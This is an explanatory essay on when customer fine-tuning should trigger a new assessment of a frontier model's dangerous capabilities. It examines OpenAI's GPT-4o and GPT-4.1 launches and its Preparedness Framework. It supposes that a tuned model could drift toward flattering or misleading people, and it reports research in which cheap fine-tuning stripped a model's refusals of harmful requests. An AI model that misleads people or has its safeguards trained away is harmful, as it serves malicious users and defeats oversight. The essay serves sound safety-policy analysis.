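# Opening fine-tuning and reinforcement fine-tuning to customers as a reason to reassess a model's risks

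## What fine-tuning access changes about a model that has already been tested

Fine-tuning means training a finished AI model further on a smaller dataset. A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, consists of billions of numbers called weights, which its developer sets during a long and expensive first round of training. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights, so the model responds differently to the same text. Several companies sell this as a service, in which a customer picks a released model (the base model), supplies training material, and gets back its own version (the customer-tuned model).

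Developers of the most capable models test them, usually before release, for abilities that could help someone do great harm, such as making a biological weapon or attacking critical computer networks. They run these tests on versions they have trained themselves. Once customers can fine-tune the model, people are using versions that did not exist when the developer tested it. How far the earlier results apply to these versions depends on what fine-tuning can change and what the tests measured.

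### What the customer controls

In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest method, the customer writes example prompts and pairs each with the answer the model should give. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, describes the steps. The customer names a base model, uploads a file of examples, and chooses a training method and settings, such as how many times the training runs through the file. Ten examples are enough to start a job, and OpenAI reports improvements from 50 to 100. After some minutes or hours, the customer receives an identifier to use in its requests in place of an ordinary model's name. The customer can also start from a model it has already fine-tuned, so changes can build up over several rounds. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies a grader, which is a program or model that scores the model's own attempts at a task.

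Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (January 2024) explains that customers update the model through an interface that gives them no direct access to its weights. The tuned model stays on the provider's machines and every request to it passes through them, so the provider can inspect the training file, test the tuned model before the customer can use it, and monitor what people do with it later. When the paper was published, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all offered such customization or had announced plans to. OpenAI has since begun to close its service. It has admitted no new users since May 2026, though existing users can continue training for some months.

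### What a capability assessment concludes

In a capability assessment, a developer tests a model and judges from the results whether it can do specified dangerous things. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes three common designs. A developer can compare the new model's scores with those of an older model that it has already judged safe enough. It can test for one skill that experts regard as the bottleneck, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. Or it can have novices work through a simulated attack, some with the model's help and some without. The comparison with an older model takes the fewest resources, but customer training can probably make it unreliable most easily, since two models with similar scores may respond quite differently to the same training.

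However the tests are designed, they are meant to show whether the model has reached a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The "Critical" threshold concerns a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. An internal group of OpenAI leaders reviews the test results and other evidence and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. That decision applies to a particular model under particular conditions of use, and OpenAI lists enabling fine-tuning as one change in those conditions that can make an earlier report inapplicable.

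The choice of version to test matters because a released model declines many dangerous requests, so a low score may reflect refusal rather than inability. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the released version of gpt-oss, OpenAI's 2025 open-weight model, scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI trained the refusals away and added training in biology, the model scored above the human expert baseline.

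Developers therefore often test a version of the model that rarely refuses requests. OpenAI's policy is to use one with a "negligible rate" of safety refusals, at the most capable settings and with the best available supporting software. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that Google's published dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards, although customers could fine-tune that model at the time. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of its models without stating how often it still refused.

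### Refusals, skill and general behaviour

Customer training can weaken a model's refusals. According to a Stanford HAI brief, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, and the model then complied with a broad range of harmful requests, including kinds that the examples had not covered. The researchers inferred that the training had removed a restraint and exposed behaviour that was already there. Training on harmless datasets also weakened refusals, though less. The models are old and providers' checks have changed, but the inference still matters for assessment because, if the ability was already there, earlier tests on a version with reduced refusals will have measured it.

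Training can also add skill or knowledge in a domain, which is what most customers pay for. Testing a reduced-refusal variant doesn't measure this effect, because removing refusals teaches the model nothing about chemistry or software. Bowen and colleagues found that versions of Meta's Llama 3 models trained to stop refusing declined far less often, while their accuracy on multiple-choice chemistry questions stayed about the same.

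It is unclear how much skill training can add. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) reports that Genie, a programming assistant that the company Cosine built on a fine-tuned GPT-4o, solved 30.08% of the tasks in a benchmark of real software faults, against a previous best of 19.27%. Genie also relied on its own surrounding software, however, so the difference does not measure the effect of training alone. The gpt-oss experiments suggest smaller gains. In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from web browsing. In cybersecurity, where the original model had never refused the test tasks, further training raised scores slightly, within the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues note that gpt-oss had already had extensive training of the same type, and that their own training sets were small and their tools simple. A customer with better data and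 tools might achieve larger gains.

The remaining change is harder to measure. A model trained for one task may start to behave differently outside that task. For example, a version trained to write sales copy might become more likely to flatter or mislead people in conversations unrelated to selling. Neither a score for dangerous ability nor a count of refusals would show this. A developer may also claim, for example, that a model reliably follows instructions and shows no sign of deception, and would have to check those claims again on the tuned version.

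### The condition for keeping an old result

The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it cannot do the dangerous thing even without safeguards. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) calls this an inability argument. *Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) says the model must fail the test tasks even after being fine-tuned for those tasks, and must keep failing them as people modify it during deployment.

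For a model that is about to open to customer training, the requirement comes down to one inequality. Let S be the score of the base model, in its reduced-refusal version, on a test of the dangerous ability. Let T be the score at which the developer would judge the threshold reached, and U the largest plausible gain from any training that the service permits. An assessment that found the model below the threshold still holds if

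S + U < T

More exactly, s(M) is the score of a model M, and M_d is the version of M produced by a permitted course of training d. Then S = s(M), and U is the maximum of s(M_d) − s(M) over every permitted d. U has to be the maximum because one customer's model is enough to do the harm.

In an invented example, a test has 100 questions and the developer sets T at 60. The released model answers 6 correctly because it declines most of them, while the reduced-refusal variant answers 41, so S is 41. If permitted training can add at most 12 points, the most dangerous customer-tuned model scores 53 and the old assessment still holds. If it can add 22, the total is 63 and the assessment fails. If the developer had tested only the released version, it would have added 12 to 6 and judged the model very safe at 18, although a customer whose training removed the refusals and taught the skill would have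 a model that scores 53. The room for added skill also shrinks as base models improve. If S is 52 for the next model, a gain of 12 points brings it to 64, and the developer needs a new assessment even though the fine-tuning service and its terms are unchanged.

How much U must cover also depends on how the developer measured S. If its testers fine-tuned the model on the dangerous task, S includes part of the gain, and U need only cover what customers could add beyond that. OpenAI matches its testing effort to the access it expects people to have, and gives fine-tuning as an example of what to do when it will release the weights. The score for a model that the public could only prompt may therefore have been measured without fine-tuning, in which case letting customers fine-tune the model later adds a gain that nobody has estimated.

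### Why the gain is rarely known

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques that improve a model after its main training and found that the benefit varies widely with the task. One case is Minerva, a Google model fine-tuned on scientific and mathematical papers. On two difficult benchmarks, fine-tuning improved performance by more than a 67-fold increase in the original model's training computation would have. On two easier ones, the improvement was equivalent to less than a ninefold increase. The figures are historical, but they show why a value of U from one test may not carry over to another. Davidson and colleagues had too little data to say how several improvements combine, though they suspected diminishing returns.

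Customers can also bring training data that the developer doesn't have. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a state with a private database of software vulnerabilities, which could use it to train a model better than any evaluator without that data. Even with good data, training may fail to bring out what a model can do, and Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls the effectiveness of such efforts "a messy empirical question". The developer is also trying to find the most a model could do after any training it permits, but can test only a handful of cases.

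The usual answer is to leave a margin. Davidson and colleagues propose a "safety buffer", under which protective measures start at a lower level of ability than the one considered dangerous, because any test score is a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its 2026 account of how it meets its legal duties, similarly refers to "appropriate safety margins" but doesn't give their size. It also reports that OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. Another developer's framework also left its margin underexplained. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave that framework 25% for its account of how later enhancements enter its assessments, and called for an explanation of the method behind its buffer. In practice, the inequality is more useful for checking a developer's reasoning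 than for calculation. A developer that keeps an old assessment after opening fine-tuning is assuming that U is smaller than T − S, even if it has not put a number on either.

### When the case for safety rests on refusals

The inequality does not help with a model that has already reached the threshold. OpenAI has treated some models as High in biology since at least July 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent. For such a model, the developer has to argue that the safeguards are sufficient. One argument in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is that malicious users cannot use the ability because the model refuses harmful tasks and resists attempts to bypass its refusals. Customer training can undermine this argument without adding any skill. Two other arguments in the framework, that monitoring catches misuse in time and that only trustworthy people have access, rely on protections outside the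 weights. They are more likely to hold after fine-tuning, provided that the monitoring also works on customer-tuned models.

Bowen and colleagues likewise recommend that if a model has dangerous abilities but refuses reliably, a company should build highly reliable safeguards before opening fine-tuning, though it may be able to offer the model through a restricted interface. Their example is OpenAI's o1, which scored 70 to 75% on their chemistry test and complied with 10 to 15% of dangerous requests. If 60% on the chemistry test were the limit, they write, OpenAI should focus on securing the model's weights and preventing malicious fine-tuning. The refusal test used only 39 questions, and they present the example as a demonstration of their method rather than an assessment of o1.

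### Hosted access and released weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, anyone can download the model and train it on their own machines with any data. The developer cannot see this training or recall the copies. "Permitted training" then means any training that anyone can carry out, now or later, and U has to cover all of it. OpenAI accepts in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that a rigorous assessment of such a release should include a reasonable range of the ways a malicious party could modify the model, including fine-tuning.

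The provider of a hosted service decides which fine-tuning methods to offer and which training files to accept, and it can tighten those rules after launch. It can also withdraw models. For example, customers' fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's models stop working when OpenAI retires the base model. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a developer who monitors use and can block risky enhancements may need a smaller buffer. This is true only to the extent that the monitoring works. Stanford HAI judged in 2024 that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models much closer to those of open ones, since its researchers had also weakened refusals with training data that content filters did not flag. If inspection stops few harmful training files, hosting does little to reduce U, and the provider's remaining advantage is that it can monitor the tuned model in use and withdraw it.

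## Fine-tuning for GPT-4o in 2024 and GPT-4.1 in 2025

OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-4o twelve days after it published the results of its risk tests on the model. GPT-4o, which works with text, images and sound, was the company's flagship at the time, and GPT-4.1 followed in April 2025. Both models are now dated. OpenAI's page for GPT-4.1 recommends that developers start with GPT-5, itself released in August 2025, for complex tasks. The two launches still show what OpenAI tested, and what it told the public, when it let customers train a leading model.

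OpenAI's *Changelog*, a dated list of its releases for developers, gives the order of events. GPT-4o became available to developers on 13 May 2024. A smaller version, GPT-4o mini, came out on 18 July and opened to fine-tuning five days later. OpenAI released an updated GPT-4o, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, on 6 August and published the system card, its account of the model's tests and safeguards, on 8 August. Developers on any paid tier could fine-tune the 6 August version on text from 20 August and on images from 1 October.

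OpenAI wrote on 20 August that it had spent "the past couple of months" testing GPT-4o fine-tuning with a handful of trusted partners, so a few customers were already fine-tuning the model when the system card came out.

### The risk tests in the system card

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) covers four categories of severe risk from the 2023 Preparedness Framework, each rated Low, Medium, High or Critical. OpenAI's policy at the time allowed it to release a model if its rating with safeguards in place was Medium or lower.

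| Category | What OpenAI tested | Main results | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 172 tasks from hacking competitions, with tools and ten attempts at each | Solved 19% of high-school tasks, 0% of college tasks and 1% of professional tasks | Low |
| Biological threats | Whether the model helped experts and novices answer questions on the stages of making a threat; separate automated questions on practical know-how | 69% on the automated questions, taking the consensus of ten answers | Low |
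| Persuasion | Articles and chatbots on political topics, compared with professional human writing | More persuasive than the human writing in 3 of 12 comparisons, but not overall | Medium |
| Model autonomy | Setting up a working copy of a model on a remote machine; software and machine-learning tasks | 0% on the complete copying tasks in 100 trials; 19% on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults | Low |

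For biology, OpenAI tested the ordinary GPT-4o and a research-only version that it had trained to answer risky questions without refusing. The card charts the pass rates of people helped by each version and of people who had only the internet. Because this training was meant to remove refusals, the results are a poor guide to how much skill customers could add. For all four categories, OpenAI reports trying various ways to bring out the model's abilities, "including custom training where relevant". Outside biology, it doesn't compare scores with and without such training, a comparison that would have helped to estimate U, the largest gain that customers could plausibly get.

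The card doesn't mention that customers would be able to fine-tune the model, or identify which dated version of the model produced the scores. OpenAI ran the risk tests throughout development, with a final sweep "before model launch". If that means the launch in May, the tests ended nearly three months before the release of the version that customers later fine-tuned.

The ratings could still be correct. GPT-4o failed almost all cybersecurity tasks above high-school level, so fine-tuning would have had to add a great deal of skill to bring it near a High rating. OpenAI could reasonably have argued that fine-tuning wouldn't close that gap, but it didn't do so in the system card or the launch announcement.

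### What OpenAI told customers about safety

The announcement of 20 August covers the safety of tuned models in two sentences. OpenAI refers to "layered safety mitigations", such as continuously running automated safety evaluations on fine-tuned models and monitoring usage to see that applications follow its policies. OpenAI's October announcement, *Introducing vision to the fine-tuning API* (2024), repeats this assurance in almost the same words.

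OpenAI didn't name a test, give a pass mark or report a result in either announcement. It also didn't explain what happens to a model that fails, or mention the 13 categories it uses for checks on tuned models. It didn't make clear whether the automated evaluations looked for dangerous abilities or only for a willingness to produce forbidden content. The difference matters because a tuned model could refuse every forbidden request in a test of willingness and still have become much better at finding faults in software.

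Between the start of GPT-4o fine-tuning and October, hundreds of thousands of developers customized OpenAI's models with text, according to the company. At that scale, automation was probably the only practical way to check every model. OpenAI's assurance was therefore only as reliable as its tests, which nobody outside the company could examine.

### How much training added to Genie

The launch announcement covers performance in much more detail. Its main example is Genie, Cosine's programming assistant, which scored 43.8% on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Each task gives a system the code of a real open-source project and a description of a fault. The system has to write a change that makes the failing tests pass without breaking anything else. OpenAI had released the Verified version a week earlier, after professional developers screened the original tasks and removed those with vague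 descriptions or unfair tests, leaving 500 tasks.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives 33.2% as the best score it obtained with untuned GPT-4o. The difference is

43.8 − 33.2 = 10.6 percentage points

or 53 more tasks out of 500. Training can't take all the credit for this either, since Genie's own surrounding software also contributed. Such software, known as a scaffold, decides which files to show the model, runs the code it writes and returns the error messages. The 33.2% came from a scaffold called Agentless, the best of several that OpenAI tried. Cosine's *Technical Report* describes Genie as a loop of the company's own design with four processes: planning, retrieving code, writing code and running it.

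Changing the scaffold can shift a model's score by more than the whole gap between Genie and untuned GPT-4o. OpenAI notes that the older GPT-4 scored between 2.7% and 28.3% on SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection of the tasks, depending on the scaffold. Cosine's *Introducing Genie, an AI software engineering model* similarly reports that GPT-4 went from 1.31% on the full benchmark to 12–15% with an "agentic loop". The maintainers of SWE-bench now run a separate comparison in which every model uses the same minimal agent, because their main leaderboard mixes very different systems.

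The underlying models also differed. OpenAI measured the 33.2% on the 13 May version of GPT-4o, while Cosine trained what The Decoder describes as a non-public variant. Cosine had previously trained models that could take in only 16,000 to 32,000 tokens (short pieces of text) at once. It found this limit held the models back however it compressed the code, and it made real progress only after getting permission to train an OpenAI model with a longer limit.

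Cosine's report doesn't isolate the effect of training, which would require running its loop with both the GPT-4o variant it received and the trained version. Cosine argues that training deserves most of the credit, since other tools use the same four processes and do worse. This is plausible, but the effects of training and the scaffold may depend on each other. Training added more than the published gap of 10.6 points within that loop if the untrained model would have done badly in a loop designed for a trained one, and less if it would have done well.

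The score itself also warrants caution. Cosine used SWE-bench as its main measure while developing Genie, which tends to favour choices that suit the benchmark. Cosine published Genie's final outputs for others to check but kept its working steps confidential, so Genie could not appear on the official leaderboard.

OpenAI suggests that a few dozen examples are enough for good results, but Genie's latest round of training used billions of tokens. At the launch price of $25 per million tokens, training on a billion would have cost $25,000, which many companies could afford. Suitable data and access to the right model were probably harder to get.

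### Other customers' results

OpenAI's other example in August was Distyl, a company that builds AI systems for large businesses. Its fine-tuned GPT-4o came first on BIRD-SQL, a test of turning ordinary questions into database queries, with 71.83% of queries giving the right result. The next system, built on a different model, scored 70.37%, and humans scored 92.96%. OpenAI gives no score for Distyl's system with untuned GPT-4o, so readers can't work out how much fine-tuning helped.

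The October announcement is closer to what an assessor needs, because it compares the tuned models with the 6 August version of GPT-4o from which customers trained them. Automat, which automates office work, trained GPT-4o to find buttons and other elements on a screen from a description, and the success rate of its software agent rose from 16.60% to 61.67%. When Automat trained the model on 200 images of insurance documents, however, the model's score for extracting information improved by only 7%. Grab, a delivery and ride-hailing company, used 100 examples and improved the model's accuracy in counting road lanes by 20%. OpenAI chose to advertise these successes, so typical gains were probably smaller. Automat's two results also show that the gain on one task is a poor guide to the gain on another, even with the same company and the same base model.

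### From ordinary tasks to dangerous ones

Training seems to help most where the base model has a particular weakness, the customer has good examples, and success is easy to check. Programming meets all three conditions, since public code is plentiful and a program either passes its tests or fails them. Genie's score is weak evidence about biology, because much of the work of making a biological weapon happens in a laboratory, where good examples are scarce and checking an answer may take weeks.

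It is better evidence about cybersecurity and autonomy. In the hacking tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-4o often began sensibly but failed to change strategy when its first attempt didn't work. In the autonomy tasks, it spent a long time debugging simple mistakes by trial and error. Cosine had met much the same problem with early versions of Genie, which had learned almost entirely from finished, working code and reacted poorly to their own errors. Cosine had Genie attempt tasks with known solutions, then trained the next version with added examples of how to correct its wrong answers. Genie's first attempts improved with each round. A customer had thus reduced, for ordinary programming, a weakness that had helped keep GPT-4o's scores low in two of OpenAI's four risk categories.

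SWE-bench was also one of the autonomy tests in the system card, where GPT-4o scored 19%. Four days after the card came out, Cosine announced that Genie had scored 30.08% on the full benchmark. If the card's figure is also for the full benchmark, as the name "SWE-bench" suggests, a customer's system had beaten GPT-4o's score in OpenAI's risk assessment by about 11 points.

This doesn't overturn the Low rating for autonomy. OpenAI explains that SWE-bench covers only a small part of what would make a model Medium in that category, and GPT-4o had failed all 100 trials of the complete copying tasks. A Medium rating also would not have blocked the release. But the 19% score no longer reflected what people could get GPT-4o to do, and the obvious next step was to repeat the copying and hacking tasks with a tuned model. Neither OpenAI nor Cosine published such a test. Cosine reported that Genie's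 reasoning and planning "generalise well" beyond software engineering and committed to careful red teaming (testing by people who try to make a system misbehave), but gave no figures for either.

### GPT-4.1 and the missing system card

OpenAI opened GPT-4.1 and a smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, to supervised fine-tuning on 14 April 2025, the day it released them, according to its changelog. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, announced that it would offer fine-tuning for both models later that week. Fine-tuning for the smallest version, GPT-4.1 nano, followed on 7 May. Any assessment of GPT-4.1 therefore needed to cover fine-tuned versions from the start.

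The new base model was already better at programming than Genie. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports that untuned GPT-4.1 scores 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, or 52.1% if the 23 tasks that would not run on OpenAI's machines count as failures. OpenAI cautions that such scores depend heavily on prompts and tools. Still, within eight months an untuned model had passed the score that Cosine reached with billions of tokens of training, and a safety margin worked out for GPT-4o would have been out of date. These scores were soon passed too. By July 2025, an agent written in 100 lines of code had scored 65%, according to SWE-bench.

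OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company justified this by saying GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence. In CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, a spokesperson pointed to a 2023 statement that OpenAI would prioritize safety testing for models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The spokesperson also cited the new Preparedness Framework, which concentrates on releases that could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards reports don't address. OpenAI had published that framework on 15 April, the day after it released GPT-4.1.

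OpenAI's benchmark results only partly support the reason. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 scored 66.3%, behind OpenAI's o1 at 75.7% and o3-mini at 77.2%. It beat both on SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI called it "a leading model for coding". In February, OpenAI had also published a system card for GPT-4.5, which GPT-4.1 was about to replace for developers.

A better argument that the base model was safe comes from o3 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released two days after GPT-4.1 and presented as setting a new standard in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI did publish a system card for these models, and concluded that neither reached High in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. If they were below the threshold, untuned GPT-4.1 very probably was too. But this argument concerns only S, the score before customer training. A model can be behind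 the frontier overall and still gain a lot from training in the area where it is strongest.

Outside testers filled a small part of the gap. SplxAI, which tests AI systems for weaknesses, set up a financial-advice chatbot with eleven security rules and ran more than 1,000 simulated cases. It found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse. Some of the difference came from using instructions written for GPT-4o, since SplxAI got better results after spending several hours writing new ones. The test measured how well the released model followed rules, and didn't cover fine-tuning or dangerous abilities. Dominik Jurinčić, a SplxAI researcher, told CyberScoop that OpenAI had advertised GPT-4.1 as a kind of successor to GPT-4o and should have expected businesses to use it widely, whether or not it counted as a frontier model.

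A month later, on 14 May, OpenAI published some safety scores on a new website called the Safety Evaluations Hub. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* quotes a statement in which OpenAI called them "a subset" of its results. According to VentureBeat, GPT-4.1 scored 0.99 out of 1 on standard tests of refusing harmful requests and 0.96 against people's attempts to talk it out of refusing, but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of the same kind of resistance. These scores are for the model as OpenAI released it, and they are a poor guide to the versions customers had by then been training for a month, because even harmless training data can weaken refusals.

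Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that the new framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. He accepted that people could disagree about whether such tests were necessary, and thought it better for OpenAI to drop a commitment than to break it. His complaint was that the company should have been "clearer about having backed off this previous commitment", as CyberScoop quotes him.

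## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework on when fine-tuning requires a new assessment

In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI promised to test fine-tuned versions of its models routinely. In version 2, published in April 2025, it made such tests depend on the access people will have to a model, so Adler was right that OpenAI had withdrawn a promise. But in version 2 OpenAI also listed, for the first time, opening fine-tuning to customers among the changes that can require a new assessment.

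### What OpenAI promised in 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) says that fine-tuning, tailored prompts and supporting software may reveal more of a model's capabilities in a particular area of risk. OpenAI therefore committed to testing the worst case it knew of. It would test the base model with good prompts, and also "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", with no safeguards in place. To judge the risk of cyberattacks, for example, it would train a version of the model to be good at hacking and test that version.

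This goes further than testing a reduced-refusal variant. It measures part of U, the gain from training, and includes it in the score S, so OpenAI has to guess less of that gain when it gives customers access to fine-tuning.

OpenAI also promised to repeat the tests often enough to catch any "non-trivial capability change" before, during and after training, including whenever a model's "effective compute" more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. The beta doesn't define effective compute, which usually means the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. A dedicated Preparedness team would report monthly to the company's leaders and board. In one of the beta's example scenarios, this team discovers a much better way of prompting and, as a result, forecasts that the next model will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI thus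 expected that new techniques, as well as new models, could change its view of a risk.

The beta doesn't mention opening fine-tuning to customers, although OpenAI already sold that service. The rule about doubling would have been a poor substitute, because a trigger that counts only computation can miss the gains from fine-tuning. A customer's training job normally uses a tiny fraction of the computation that went into the base model, yet fine-tuning can help more than a far larger increase in computation would, as it did for Minerva. The general duty to catch capability changes was broad enough to include customers' models, provided someone at OpenAI was testing them. If OpenAI had kept its promise to train and test dangerous versions itself, it would also have had less need for a separate rule for customers.

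### The 2025 clause on enabling fine-tuning

Version 2 applies to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. A Safeguards Report describes how severe harm could occur, the protections against it, how well they work and how much risk remains. A separate Capabilities Report contains the results of the dangerous-capability tests and anything that affects how to interpret them.

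OpenAI gives four examples of deployments that the framework covers. One, in section 3.2, is a significant change in an existing model's deployment conditions, such as "enabling finetuning, releasing weights, or significant new features", that makes either report "no longer reasonably applicable". The other three are new frontier models, AI agents that substantially advance the state of the art, and updated or distilled models that prove unexpectedly capable. (A distilled model is trained to imitate another, usually larger, model.)

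The grammar suggests that enabling fine-tuning is a change that might make the old reports inapplicable, and that the framework applies only if it does. The general rule about a plausible chance of reaching a threshold also supports this reading over the broader one, in which enabling fine-tuning always makes the old reports inapplicable and OpenAI must always reassess. OpenAI could therefore, without breaking its policy, open a model to fine-tuning, conclude that its existing reports still hold, and run no new tests.

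The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), drew a stricter rule from the same passages. He argued that an assessment can clear a model only under a fixed set of conditions, so OpenAI should state those conditions with the result, for example that a rating holds only if nobody can fine-tune the model, and repeat the tests if the conditions change. Outsiders could more easily check whether OpenAI was following this rule, because anyone can see whether a company has started to sell fine-tuning. The rule also goes beyond what OpenAI promised, and would sometimes require tests that are very unlikely to change the result.

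The narrower rule is hard to follow in practice, though, because whether an old report still applies depends on how much customers' training could add to the model's capabilities, which is what a new assessment would measure. OpenAI must therefore estimate this roughly before deciding whether to assess it carefully. Version 2 doesn't specify what evidence the estimate needs, how large a margin to leave or whether anyone must write it down. OpenAI could get some evidence with little effort by fine-tuning a few versions of the model on tasks close to the dangerous ones and comparing their scores with the original's.

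### Who decides whether the clause applies

In ambiguous cases, the Safety Advisory Group, the internal group of leaders that reviews test results, makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a model. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members to one-year terms, and the chair makes final decisions when needed. OpenAI doesn't name anyone to judge whether a case is ambiguous. If the staff who launch a fine-tuning service think the old reports plainly still apply, version 2 doesn't require them to ask the group.

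It is also less clear than in 2023 who would notice the problem. The beta assigned the Preparedness team to run evaluations and watch for misuse, but version 2 doesn't assign that team any duties by name. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists.

Once OpenAI accepts that the framework covers a change, staff run a set of automated tests, each with a warning score set in advance, and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for slower work such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies. A model that has crossed the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. The group then makes a recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate, who makes the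 final decision and can also act without the group. OpenAI's board can reverse the decision. Mowshowitz concluded that the framework commits OpenAI to very little, since its leaders can overrule or rewrite the process.

Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether OpenAI had applied the clause. The company promises to publish its findings for "major deployments" and to keep internal records of the group's decisions, which employees may ask to see in summary. It doesn't promise to announce when it has considered a change and found no need for new tests.

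### How much fine-tuning the tests should include

A new assessment would be of little use if OpenAI only repeated the old tests on the old model. The rule that elicitation should match expected access addresses this. Its only example is fine-tuning for released weights, which OpenAI later did with gpt-oss. The same principle applies to a hosted service whose customers can fine-tune the model, although the example could be read to mean that tests for hosted services need no fine-tuning.

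OpenAI could reasonably test a hosted fine-tuning service more narrowly than released weights. It could limit its testers to the training methods it offers customers and to training files that would pass its data screening. Because it would then be relying on the screening to block all other files, it would need evidence that the screening works.

Under the rule, it also matters when OpenAI decides to offer fine-tuning. If it already plans to do so when it first tests a model, the access is expected and fine-tuned versions belong in the original assessment. OpenAI had partners fine-tuning GPT-4o before it published the system card, and it opened GPT-4.1 to fine-tuning on the day of release. If version 2 had applied, OpenAI should have tested fine-tuned versions of both models from the start, but the beta, with its broader promise, was still the company's public policy at both launches. The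 clause in section 3.2 is most useful when OpenAI decides to offer fine-tuning after finishing an assessment that assumed customers could only prompt the model.

OpenAI concedes in version 2 that any single round of elicitation gives a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. It promises to follow new elicitation techniques and to reassess its evaluations "as needed". This promise replaced the beta's more specific schedule, including the rule about a doubling of effective compute.

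### Whether footnote 6 covers customers' versions

A footnote to section 3.2 appears to relax the rules for fine-tuned models. It covers models that "we distill, fine-tune, or quantize" from one that OpenAI has already judged not to cross a High threshold. (Quantizing a model means storing its weights less precisely so that it is cheaper to run.) Such models "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe their capabilities have increased significantly.

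The footnote probably covers only the versions OpenAI trains for itself. It belongs to the example about updated and distilled models, which are OpenAI's own products, and enabling fine-tuning is part of a different example. If the footnote exempted every version that customers train from a model below High, OpenAI would have little reason to list enabling fine-tuning as a change that can make a Capabilities Report out of date. The word "we" could just about include customers' versions, since OpenAI's computers carry out the training.

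The reasoning behind the footnote doesn't apply well to customers' versions either. OpenAI knows what it trained its own versions to do, and would probably notice if one had gained a dangerous skill. With a customer's version, it has to work this out from the training file, automated tests or later use. The word "ordinarily" also describes the typical case, but U has to describe the worst one.

The footnote also treats a model far below High the same as one just below it. On the invented test from earlier, with 100 questions and a threshold of 60, a model that scores 20 and a model that scores 58 both count as below High, although three more correct answers would take the second one past the threshold. Even if OpenAI applied the footnote to customers, it would still have to consider the exception for significant increases in capability. Genie's programming results would be a reason to re-examine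 a model's cybersecurity tests.

### A model well below High

Suppose a model answers 15 of the 100 questions in its reduced-refusal version, which OpenAI tested without further training. OpenAI now wants to offer supervised fine-tuning, and customers' training would have to add 45 points to bring the model to the threshold. If similar models had gained between 5 and 12 points from training on similar material, even double the largest gain would leave the model 21 points short of the threshold. OpenAI could reasonably find that there is no plausible chance of reaching High and that the Capabilities Report still applies. Version 2 would then require no new assessment.

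That conclusion would hold only for the category tested. Version 2 tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and OpenAI would need to make the same estimate for all three. A model could be far from High in biology but close to it in cybersecurity, where good training data is easier to find. OpenAI would also have to reconsider if it later added a more powerful training method to the service, such as the reinforcement fine-tuning it introduced for o4-mini, because the estimate covered only supervised fine-tuning.

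### A model above High that relies on refusals

A second invented model scores 70, so OpenAI has treated it as High and written a Safeguards Report. The report's main claim is that malicious users can't get dangerous help because the model refuses and resists attempts to persuade it to comply. Opening fine-tuning doesn't change the finding that the model is High, although OpenAI would have to ask whether training could raise it to Critical. But it casts doubt on the report's main claim, since even harmless training data can weaken refusals.

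OpenAI would need a new Safeguards Report before it let customers train this model, even though the model already has one. The framework's general rule covers only risks that no existing Safeguards Report addresses, but the example in section 3.2 expressly includes a change in deployment conditions that makes an existing report inapplicable.

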